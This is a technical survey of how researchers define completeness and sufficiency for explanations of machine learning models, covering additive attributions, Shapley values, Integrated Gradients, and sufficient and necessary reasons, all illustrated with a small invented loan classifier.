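# Completeness and sufficiency of explanations of machine learning models

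## What can it mean to call an explanation complete or sufficient?

Completeness and sufficiency are requirements that researchers place on explanations of machine learning models. Roughly, an explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters, and sufficient if someone could work out the thing it explains from the explanation alone. Neither word has a settled technical meaning. Some researchers call an explanation complete if it is a list of numbers with the right sum, and others if it describes every internal part that contributes to some behaviour, so an explanation can easily meet one of these standards and fail the other.

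A machine learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure fits to examples. A lender's model might take a set of facts about an applicant, called input features, and return a verdict on the loan or a probability for each possible verdict. The verdict is called the model's prediction, even though it forecasts nothing. In principle anyone can check how a model reached a prediction by following the arithmetic, but in practice there is far too much of it. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that performs about 10 billion operations to classify a single image.

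### The forms an explanation takes

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of aspects of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. This definition is deliberately broad. The review covers 361 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 and sorts explanations into fourteen types. The most common type is a set of importance scores for features.

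An attribution gives each input feature a score for its share in one output of the model. A cruder kind of explanation is a subset of the input without scores, such as the six words of a film review that supposedly made a classifier label it hostile. Researchers who work with text call such a subset a rationale.

Both forms use the features that the model receives, which for images are pixels. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) object that pixel weights only show which parts of one image mattered, whereas people tend to explain things through concepts. A concept is a property that means something to people, such as stripes or a wheel. Researchers represent it either as a labelled variable or as a direction in the model's activations, which are the numbers that its internal layers compute. An explanation can then consist of a set of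 concepts.

A circuit is a subset of the model's internal components and connections that, according to its proposer, carries out a certain behaviour. Circuits do not appear among the fourteen types. An explanation can also be text, which is perhaps the form that deserves the most suspicion. Gilpin and colleagues describe systems that learn from human-written explanations to produce a "because" sentence, and point out that in one of them the sentence comes after the network has made its decision. Finally, an explanation can be a surrogate or proxy model, which is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, trained to imitate the original.

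Each of these forms can apply to a single prediction or to the whole model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) uses the standard term "local" for an explanation of the model's output on a particular input. A global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. An applicant who asks why the lender's model approved her wants a local explanation, and a good one may reveal nothing about the next applicant. An auditor wants a global explanation. Nauta and colleagues found that most methods explain single predictions, so much of what the literature calls complete is complete only for a single prediction.

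### Two general definitions

Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations on two scales, interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for its user and uses vocabulary the user understands. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. On this view, a neural network always has a perfectly complete explanation, because its owner can print out every operation and parameter.

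The printout is an odd ideal of completeness, because nobody can anticipate a network's behavior from 50 million numbers without running the network. "Anticipate" therefore has to mean anticipate given unlimited time for arithmetic. Gilpin and colleagues treat this difficulty as a lack of interpretability, not of completeness. They argue that the most accurate explanations are hard to read and the most readable ones often have little predictive power, so researchers should judge a method across the whole range of tradeoffs between accuracy and readability, not at a single point. Part of their reason is ethical, since they think it is wrong to win a user's trust with a simplified description whose limitations the user cannot understand.

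Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, agrees that the field often puts interpretability first, at the expense of completeness and sometimes of realism, but argues that this is broadly the right approach. This argument concerns the value of completeness and doesn't change its definition.

In their survey, Gilpin and colleagues propose several tests of completeness, and not all of them fit this definition. They would test a proxy model by how closely it approximates the original, which fits the idea of anticipating behaviour. Other explanations are tested for completeness on a substitute task. A salience map, which highlights the regions of an image that a model is sensitive to, doesn't predict outputs, but a tester can compare it with a brute-force measurement, covering each region in turn and recording how much the output changes. Because a network may be too complex to approximate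 everywhere, they also suggest measuring "local completeness", the error of the simplified description near the one input it is meant to explain.

Nauta and colleagues separate some of these. They distinguish twelve properties of explanations, including correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). This makes accuracy, which Gilpin and colleagues included in completeness, a separate property. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) compares the pair to precision and recall. Correctness would be the share of listed causes that the model used, and completeness would be the share of the causes the model used that are listed. The comparison helps as long as someone can count the causes, which is difficult when either of two features alone would have been enough to produce the output.

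Completeness has two forms. Output-completeness is the extent to which an explanation covers the model's output, and reasoning-completeness is the extent to which it describes the model's internal workings. The printout of all parameters is fully reasoning-complete. A surrogate that gives the same predictions as the original may be fully output-complete but contain no information about the original's reasoning. Nauta and colleagues stress this point because researchers sometimes present agreement in outputs as evidence of correctness. They cite a theoretical result by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier, one can construct another that gives the same output on all the data but produces arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. Matching outputs therefore cannot establish how a model reasons.

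An explanation can also be output-complete or correct without being both. An explanation of an image classification that highlights a single relevant pixel may be correct, but it is probably not output-complete. One that highlights the entire image is output-complete, but its importance scores are probably wrong.

The distinction also explains why sources seem to disagree about how much attention completeness gets. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) lists the neglect of completeness as a limitation of existing evaluations. Yet in the count by Nauta and colleagues, output-completeness is one of the two properties that researchers measure most often when they introduce a new method. The 2019 complaint is about whether other explanations exist for the same prediction, and a high rate of agreement between surrogate and model does not show this.

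### Sufficient statistics

The word "sufficient" already had a technical meaning in statistics. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the purpose of statistical methods as reducing data, which means replacing a mass of figures too large to take in with a few quantities that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. A statistic, meaning any quantity calculated from a sample, is sufficient for an unknown parameter when no other statistic from the same sample adds information about that parameter.

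Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times to estimate its chance p of landing heads, and gets seven heads. Any particular sequence with seven heads has probability p⁷(1 − p)³, and there are 120 such sequences. Given that there were seven heads, each sequence has probability 1/120 whatever p is. The order of the tosses therefore gives no further information about p, and the number of heads is called a sufficient statistic. A summary that is not sufficient loses relevant information. Fisher gave the example of estimating the spread of a normal population from either the average size of the deviations or the average of their squares. Both formulas give the right value for the whole population, but the one based on squares uses all the relevant information in a sample, and its result has 14 per cent greater weight.

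To carry the idea over to explanations, put the input in place of the sample and the model's output in place of the parameter. The explanation is the summary. If T(x) is the explanation of input x and f(x) the model's output, then T is sufficient when some rule r satisfies

f(x) = r(T(x))

for every input x under consideration. Put differently, no two inputs may share an explanation and differ in their output. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, note that other authors call this sort of sufficiency "completeness", and they base their own completeness score for sets of concepts on the assumption that the scores of a complete set are a sufficient statistic for the model's output. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, likewise treats the two words as one property, but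 lists two ways to test it. A tester can train a secondary model to recover the prediction from the explanation, or can collect inputs with the same or similar explanations and compute the share that receive the same prediction.

The whole input is always sufficient in this statistical sense, so requiring sufficiency has no effect unless the explanation must also be short or readable. Statisticians also call a statistic "complete" if no function of it averages to zero under every value of the parameter, apart from functions that are zero with probability one. Explanation research does not use the word that way. In an older, logical sense, one fact is sufficient for another if the first guarantees the second. This sense fits a single case, such as three facts about an applicant that guarantee her approval, whereas the statistical sense concerns a way of summarising inputs in general.

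### Four choices behind every definition

Anyone who defines completeness or sufficiency has to decide what the explanation should recover, for which inputs, how to test it and how much error to allow. Authors do not always state all four choices. The tests that Nauta and colleagues collected show how much these choices vary.

| Test | What should be recovered | Over which inputs | What the tester does | What counts as passing |
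|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation check | The model's decision | The inputs explained | Gives the model only the explanation as input | The decision, or the accuracy over many inputs, stays about the same |
| Deletion check | Nothing: the decision should change | The inputs explained | Gives the model the input without the features in the explanation | Accuracy drops significantly |
| Fidelity | The model's output | A sample of inputs | Runs the explanation as a predictor beside the model | A high share of agreement or a low average error |
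| Predictive performance | The true label | A labelled test set | Runs the explanation as a predictor and scores it against the labels | High accuracy, sometimes relative to the model's |
| White-box check | The internal reasoning | Cases from a model whose reasoning is known | Compares the explanation with that reasoning | Close correspondence |

Definitions of completeness differ most in whether the explanation should recover the true label, the model's output, or its internal computation. Recovering the output is different from recovering the true label, even when the model is accurate. Suppose a model that decides between two classes and its surrogate are each right on 90 of 100 cases. If their ten mistakes fall on different cases, they disagree on twenty cases even though their accuracies are equal. Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the two sets of predictions directly.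 Recovering the internal computation is more demanding still, and they report that authors often assess this reasoning-completeness only qualitatively.

The range of inputs an explanation covers may be a single case, its neighbourhood, a test set or every possible input. A claim that holds on a test set can fail on an unusual input. A wider range is not always better, because it may include inputs that never arise, and the model's behaviour on those may not matter.

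The test matters because different forms of explanation must be tested differently. A decision tree can make predictions by itself, but if the explanation is a handful of words, the tester must feed them to the model and decide what to put in place of the other words. The tester also chooses the direction of the test. The deletion check tests whether the model needs certain features, not whether they are enough, yet Nauta and colleagues classify it under output-completeness. One might also test people instead of models, to see whether they can use the explanation to predict what the model will do.

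A definition may require that the output never change, rarely change, or change little on average. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 95 per cent of cases is wrong about one in twenty, and those errors may all involve the same kind of applicant. It also matters whether the explanation must preserve the decision or the probability behind it, because a probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing a two-way decision. Some tolerance is usually unavoidable, since blanking out part of an image distorts it and can change the output for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Nauta and colleagues therefore advise testers to compare the result with the effect of random deletions.

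### A loan classifier

These choices are easiest to compare on a model small enough to write out in full. Take an invented lender whose model has three input features, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Feature x1 records whether the lender has verified the applicant's income, x2 whether the applicant has a guarantor, and x3 whether the applicant offers collateral. The model approves the loan if income is verified and there is a guarantor or collateral (or both):

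f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

An output of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. The prediction to explain is the approval of an applicant with all three features, (1,1,1). Some methods explain an output by comparing the input with a reference input, called the baseline. Here the baseline is (0,0,0), an applicant with none of the three features. All eight possible inputs are equally likely. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic wherever a definition averages over inputs, but real applicants would not be evenly distributed, since people with a verified income probably have collateral more often than others do.

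| x1: income verified | x2: guarantor | x3: collateral | f: output | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | baseline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the applicant |

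## Is an explanation complete when its attributions add up to the output?

The applicant with all three features gets her loan, and she might ask how much each feature had to do with it. One possible answer gives 2/3 to her verified income and 1/6 each to her guarantor and her collateral. These numbers add up to 1, which is also the difference between her output and the baseline output. Additive completeness is the requirement that attributions always add up in this way. Write f for the model, x for the input, b for the baseline and φ₁, …, φₙ for the attributions to the n features. The requirement is then

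φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b)

Some methods compare the input with a distribution of inputs and replace f(b) with the average output over that distribution.

An example from before the deep learning literature shows why someone might want attributions to add up. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) considers a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the product of the amount bought, the price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5. An obvious way to divide responsibility is to multiply each change by the slope of spending in that variable at the final values. This gives 18, 82.5 and 30, or 130.5 in total, but spending rose by only 86. A manager who used these figures to assign blame would therefore account for about 50% more than the actual increase.

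Sun and Sundararajan call the requirement the completeness condition, and economists who study cost sharing call it budget balance. Game theorists call it efficiency when they discuss the Shapley value, a rule Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards through its layers, has a conservation rule under which every layer receives the same total. DeepLIFT, another backward method, has "summation-to-delta", where delta is the output's difference from a reference output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, for which the usual term is completeness. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) treats most of these names as synonyms. They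 nearly are, but conservation makes the input scores sum to f(x) itself, so it matches the formula above only when the baseline output is 0, as it is for the lender.

### Two methods that always add up

To compute Shapley values, we start with the baseline applicant, switch her features one at a time to the real applicant's values, and credit each feature with the change in output when it is switched. We then average each feature's credits over every possible order. The loan has three features, so there are six orders. Verified income changes the output from 0 to 1 in the four orders where it comes second or third. In the other two, it comes first, and the feature that comes second gets the credit. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for verified income and 1/6 for each of the other two features.

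It is easy to prove that these credits add up. If the outputs along one order are v₀, v₁, …, vₙ, the credits are

(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (vₙ − vₙ₋₁) = vₙ − v₀

because every intermediate output appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total is f(x) − f(b) in every order, and therefore also in the average. The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of features that come before feature i:

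φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The value function v assigns an output to each set of "present" features. Here, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest take the baseline's. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of present features, and Ancona and colleagues put the limit of exact calculation at around 20 to 25 features.

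Integrated Gradients changes all the features together, along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and accumulates the effect of each:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + t(x − b) ) dt

Integrated Gradients needs a function with slopes, but the loan table has only eight rows. The polynomial x1(x2 + x3 − x2x3) agrees with all eight and is smooth in between. At the point (t, t, t), its slope in x1 is 2t − t², which integrates to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 as t goes from 0 to 1. Its slope in both x2 and x3 is t − t², which integrates to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. These attributions are the same as the Shapley values.

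Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the short proof that these numbers must add up. By the chain rule, the sum of the slopes, each multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ, is the rate at which f changes as t increases. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(b), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The same argument works for any smooth path from b to x, but it requires the slopes to exist along the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the larger of two inputs, max(x1, x2), has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0,0) to (1,1), so Integrated Gradients does not exist there. The proof also fails for a model that jumps from refusal to approval at a threshold. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the integrals sum to 0 even when the output changes.

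Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree exactly when the function, like this polynomial, is multilinear (no variable appears with a power above one), apart from added terms that each involve a single variable. Replacing x1 with x1² in the polynomial leaves the eight rows of the table and the Shapley values unchanged, but Integrated Gradients now gives 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12. The lender would still make the same decision on every possible applicant. The attributions change because Integrated Gradients uses the function's slopes at points such as (½, ½, ½), where no applicant can be.

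### The total does not fix the shares

Both answers sum to 1, but so do (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 0, 1) and (5, −3, −1). Even random numbers can be made additively complete by scaling them, provided their total isn't zero. Sufficiency in the statistical sense doesn't separate good lists from bad ones either. Every complete list is sufficient in this sense, because its attributions plus the baseline output equal the prediction, and that includes a list that gives the whole difference to the first feature for every applicant.

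A method's attributions can also add up to the output on one input by coincidence. Occlusion resets each feature to its baseline value in turn and records the drop in output. For the approved applicant, it gives 1 for income and 0 for both the guarantor and the collateral, because removing either one leaves the other in place. These sum to the output of 1, although she would have been refused if she had neither. For an applicant with verified income and a guarantor but no collateral, occlusion gives 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 2 when the output is 1. Additive completeness requires attributions to add up for every model, input and baseline, so this second case shows that occlusion lacks it.

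The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the choice of method. These are the Shapley values for the same approval with different baselines:

| Baseline | Difference to divide | Income verified | Guarantor | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0): none of the features | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| (1,0,0): verified income only | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0,1,1): everything except verified income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
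| (1,1,0): everything except collateral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all eight inputs | 5/8 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Verified income gets all of the attribution or none of it, depending on the comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through a similar case with the function x1x2 and concludes that both answers are valid because they answer different questions. This seems right, but it means that "how much did my income contribute?" has no answer until someone says compared with whom.

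### Which further axioms single out the Shapley value?

Shapley proved that once the baseline and the value function are chosen, only one attribution rule satisfies efficiency and three other axioms. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that are interchangeable in v. The dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for a feature that never changes v. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of value functions to equal the same weighted sum of the attributions for each function.

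The loan example illustrates the proof. Its value function is x1x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3. The product x1x2 is 1 when income and guarantor are both present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives collateral nothing for this product, and symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally between income and guarantor. Likewise, x1x3 gives 1/2 each to income and collateral, and x1x2x3 gives 1/3 to each feature. By linearity, income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and the other two features get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. Every value function that assigns 0 to the empty set is a weighted sum of such products, so the axioms determine every attribution uniquely.

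All four are needed. Drop any one and another rule becomes possible:

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | Income, guarantor, collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The Banzhaf value, which weights all sets S equally | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 (total 5/4) |
| Symmetry | Use only the order income, guarantor, collateral | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dummy | Divide the total equally among all features | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
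| Linearity | Divide the total equally among features that ever change v | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The rules in the last two rows agree here only because every feature matters. If the lender also recorded shoe size and ignored it, the first of these two rules would give shoe size a quarter of the credit. The players in the formula don't have to be input features, and Yeh and colleagues use it to divide a completeness score among concepts.

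On smooth models with continuous inputs, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom, symmetry, linearity and continuity. The two methods can still give different attributions, as the x1² version of the loan example shows. Ancona and colleagues' claim that only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms is therefore too strong for models with continuous inputs. Shapley's uniqueness theorem covers methods that use only the values of v, whereas Integrated Gradients also uses the model's behaviour between the points where v is evaluated.

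Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness theorems. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that researchers found counterexamples to the original 2017 claim, and they repair it with other axioms. In one version, they consider only methods that follow a path on which no feature reverses direction. Among these, Integrated Gradients is the only one that treats symmetric features alike and doesn't depend on the variables' units or zero points. These axioms are reasonable enough, but someone who doesn't care about them has no reason to accept the result.

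### Can a user predict the model from complete attributions?

People usually want attributions in order to answer another question. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, and an auditor wants to know whether the model reacts to something it should ignore. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at such questions.

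Attributions can add up to the output without showing how the model would respond to a change in the input. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone, on a scale from 0 to 2, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant at 1. In one model, the score is half the income. In another, the score rises to 0.75 at an income of 0.5, then falls by 0.5 for each further unit of income. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 0.5 for the applicant, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 in both. Yet more income would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second.

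Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a user who must decide between two descriptions of how the output changes as one feature varies within some distance of the input. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
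- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that match either description near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first description holds, and sensitivity is the corresponding chance when the second holds. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, and a coin flip achieves equality, with both at one half.

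The theorem does not cover the loan classifier, because its three features can't vary continuously. With only eight rows, a user can look up the effect of a change anyway. The theorem is also a worst-case result, since the user has to do well on every model in the class, including models that no training procedure would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this second limitation with a proof and with experiments. For the very simple family of models axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline the sign of the attribution differs from that of the local slope with probability between 1/4 and 1/2. In the experiments, they used eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each one they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples and varied individual features by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and Integrated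 Gradients came close to random guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on the simple tables, but no method did better on images.

So the theorem matters beyond contrived models, but it doesn't show that complete attributions are false. These attributions compare the model's output at two points that may be far apart, while users read them as describing how the model behaves near one of those points. For users who want to know about that nearby behavior, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model many times.

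Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), found a related conflict between completeness and a property they call weak dependence. Many networks are piecewise linear, and an explanation has this property if it depends only on which linear piece the input falls in. One might want this because the model responds to changes in the same way throughout a piece. On the falling stretch of the second income model, the slope is −0.5 everywhere, but a complete attribution has to change with the output, from 0.5 at an income of 1 to 0.25 at an income of 1.5. The conflict remains even under a looser kind of completeness, in which a rule may combine the attributions with the input to recover the output. The rule would need the constant term of the linear piece as well as its slopes, and n attributions can't in general encode n + 1 numbers. Srinivas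 and Fleuret's own method, FullGrad, avoids the conflict by adding terms for the constants inside the network, so its explanation is no longer just a list of feature scores.

### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Their value function v(S) is the average output over all inputs that share the applicant's values for the features in S, with every input equally likely.

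The loan model already shows a mild form of the problem. It refuses an applicant who has a guarantor and collateral but no verified income, (0,1,1). The unverified income alone guarantees the refusal, so her guarantor and collateral are irrelevant. Her Shapley values are still −11/24 for income and 1/24 each for the guarantor and collateral. They add up to −3/8, which is her output of 0 minus the average output of 3/8.

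Attributions can even have exactly the right sum while giving credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's classifiers has four yes/no features and returns 0 for the input (0,0,1,1). Fixing features 1 and 2 guarantees that output, as does fixing features 2 and 4, so only feature 3 is irrelevant. The Shapley values, calculated from their truth table, are −1/8, −1/3, 1/12 and 0, so feature 3 gets some credit and feature 4 gets none. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four kinds of misranking, and this example contains all four. That paper found its cases by a brute-force search over small functions, which left open whether they were oddities. Huang and Marques-Silva later proved that such functions exist for any number of features above a very small minimum, but the proof doesn't establish how often trained models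 behave this way.

One reply, which Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva themselves give in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), is that the fault lies in the value function. Suppose v(S) is 1 when fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 when it doesn't. An irrelevant feature then never changes v, so the dummy axiom gives it zero. The values in the four-feature example become 1/6, 2/3, 0, 1/6, and the refused applicant's become 1, 0, 0. Shapley's axioms still hold, including efficiency for the new v, but the values are no longer additively complete for the model, because they sum to 1, the change in v from having no guarantee to having one, instead of the difference in output.

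A defender of the averages could also reject the repair. Learning that an applicant has a guarantor raises her average output from 3/8 to 1/2, and 1/24 fairly reflects that, even if the guarantor made no difference in her case. The two sides are measuring different things, and the harm comes when someone mistakes one measure for the other. Huang and Marques-Silva's argument is strong when a user treats the ranking as a list of features to investigate.

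The value function also determines whether a feature the model never reads can receive credit. Suppose the lender's file has a fourth entry, "payslip received", which the model ignores but which always matches verified income. If v replaces missing features independently of the known ones, the payslip gets zero credit. If v conditions on the known features, a received payslip implies verified income, so the two entries are interchangeable and symmetry gives them equal credit. Sarpong and Commey note that these two choices agree only when the features are independent, which they won't be in a real loan file.

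### Completeness error and reporting

In practice even the sum may be slightly off, because software usually replaces the integral in Integrated Gradients with an average over a limited number of points on the line. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this completeness error as the absolute gap between the sum of the attributions and f(x) − f(b), and removes it by using networks for graph data that compute polynomials. A standard integration rule with m well-chosen points is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1. In a network with four blocks, the slopes along the line are polynomials of degree at most 15, so eight points are enough, and the measured error then fell to the level of the computer's rounding error. The networks stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy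 of ordinary ones on four of five benchmarks and did slightly better on the fifth. The guarantee covers only the raw score before its conversion to a probability, and it doesn't apply to networks with standard activation functions.

A large completeness error is a clear sign of bad integration, but integration can also be bad when the error is small. On the loan polynomial, the correct attributions are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Using only the midpoint of the line gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, with a completeness error of 1/4. Using only the endpoint gives 1, 0 and 0, which has no completeness error but is further from the correct attributions.

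Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, including the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms satisfied and the approximation budget. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement means little unless the methods share these settings. They consider checking the sum trivial for a method that is complete by construction. Instead, they ask for evidence that randomising the model's parameters or training labels changes the attributions, and for at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability.

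## When is part of the input sufficient for the prediction?

Suppose an explanation attributes 2/3 of a loan approval to the applicant's verified income and 1/6 each to her guarantor and her collateral. She still can't tell which of the three she could have done without. A sufficient reason is more useful to her here, because it consists of a few features that were enough for the approval, whatever the others had been.

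Let x be the input to explain, S a set of its features and R the remaining features. S is sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for every possible input z

A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction on an input x if the prediction stays the same whenever the features in S keep their values from x, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of this kind. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses this name for what earlier work called a PI-explanation. "PI" stands for "prime implicant", the term in logic for a minimal combination of values that makes a formula true. Other authors use the term "abductive explanation".

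There are two sufficient reasons for approving the applicant with all three features. Verified income and a guarantor ensure approval with or without collateral, and verified income and collateral ensure it with or without a guarantor. Neither pair can be reduced to a single feature, because the lender refuses both (1,0,0) and (0,1,1). Unlike an attribution, a sufficient reason needs no baseline and no assumption about how common each kind of applicant is.

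### Complete and necessary reasons

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons, which means joining them with OR. For this applicant it is

(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

This complete reason is also the lender's whole rule, but only because the applicant has every feature that counts in her favour. For the applicant (1,1,0), the only sufficient reason is {x1, x2}, so the complete reason is x1 AND x2. The lender also approves (1,0,1), which this complete reason doesn't cover. The two applicants share only a verified income, which doesn't guarantee approval by itself. So a complete reason lists every way in which one input's own values guarantee the prediction, but it may omit other combinations of values that guarantee the same prediction.

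Two papers define "necessary" differently. Darwiche and Hirth call a single feature value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, as verified income does here. Changing exactly one necessary value always changes the decision. They reserve "necessary reason" for a decision that has only one sufficient reason, so the approval of (1,1,1) has no necessary reason. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) defines necessary reasons as the prime implicates of the complete reason, which are the OR-statements that follow from it and would no longer follow if they lost any of their parts. Under this definition, every decision has necessary reasons unless the model returns the same output for all inputs. The complete reason for approving (1,1,1), x1 AND (x2 OR x3), implies both x1 and (x2 OR x3), so the necessary reasons are {x1} and {x2, x3}.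 This report uses the 2022 definition.

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Complete reason | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | Approved | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} | x1 AND (x2 OR x3) | {x1}, {x2, x3} |
| (1,1,0) | Approved | {x1, x2} | x1 AND x2 | {x1}, {x2} |
| (0,1,1) | Refused | {x1} | NOT x1 | {x1} |
| (0,0,0) | Refused | {x1}, {x2, x3} | NOT x1 OR (NOT x2 AND NOT x3) | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} |

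Darwiche and Ji prove that necessary reasons are the same as contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can be altered to change the decision. The last row therefore shows how the applicant with nothing can get her loan: she can verify her income and either find a guarantor or offer collateral. Each kind of reason also determines the other, because every sufficient reason is a minimal set that includes at least one feature from each necessary reason, and vice versa.

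A yes/no feature can be changed in only one way, but when features have more possible values, only some changes to a necessary reason may alter the prediction. In one of Darwiche and Ji's examples, an admissions model rejects a student with a medium grade average who failed both the essay and the interview. Her grades and essay result together form a necessary reason for the rejection. Raising her grades to high and passing the essay would get her admitted, but lowering her grades and passing the essay wouldn't.

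### How one sufficient reason can mislead

Suppose the law forbids the lender from favouring applicants who have a guarantor, perhaps because people from poor families rarely find one. Having a guarantor is then a protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

If the lender shows an auditor only {x1, x2} as the reason for the approval of (1,1,1), the auditor may conclude that the applicant needed her guarantor, although her collateral would have been enough. If the lender shows only {x1, x3}, the auditor may conclude that guarantors don't affect the model's decisions, although the model approves (1,1,0) and refuses (1,0,0). Either explanation could mislead the auditor, even though both exactly satisfy the definition of a sufficient reason.

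Checking the full list of sufficient reasons avoids both mistakes. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If one reason contains none, the decision stays the same however the protected features change. Conversely, if no change to the protected features can alter the decision, the unprotected features are sufficient by themselves, so some minimal subset of them is a sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when a protected feature appears in at least one sufficient reason for some decision. The two reasons for the approval of (1,1,1) therefore show that this decision is unbiased and that the classifier is biased.

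Changing the protected features one at a time can miss a biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed an exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Bob, a man from a rich town, has good grades but failed the exam. The college would still have admitted him if only his sex or only his town had been different. His two sufficient reasons are having good grades and being male, and having good grades and coming from a rich town. Both include a protected feature, so the decision is biased, and changing both protected features at once would reverse it.

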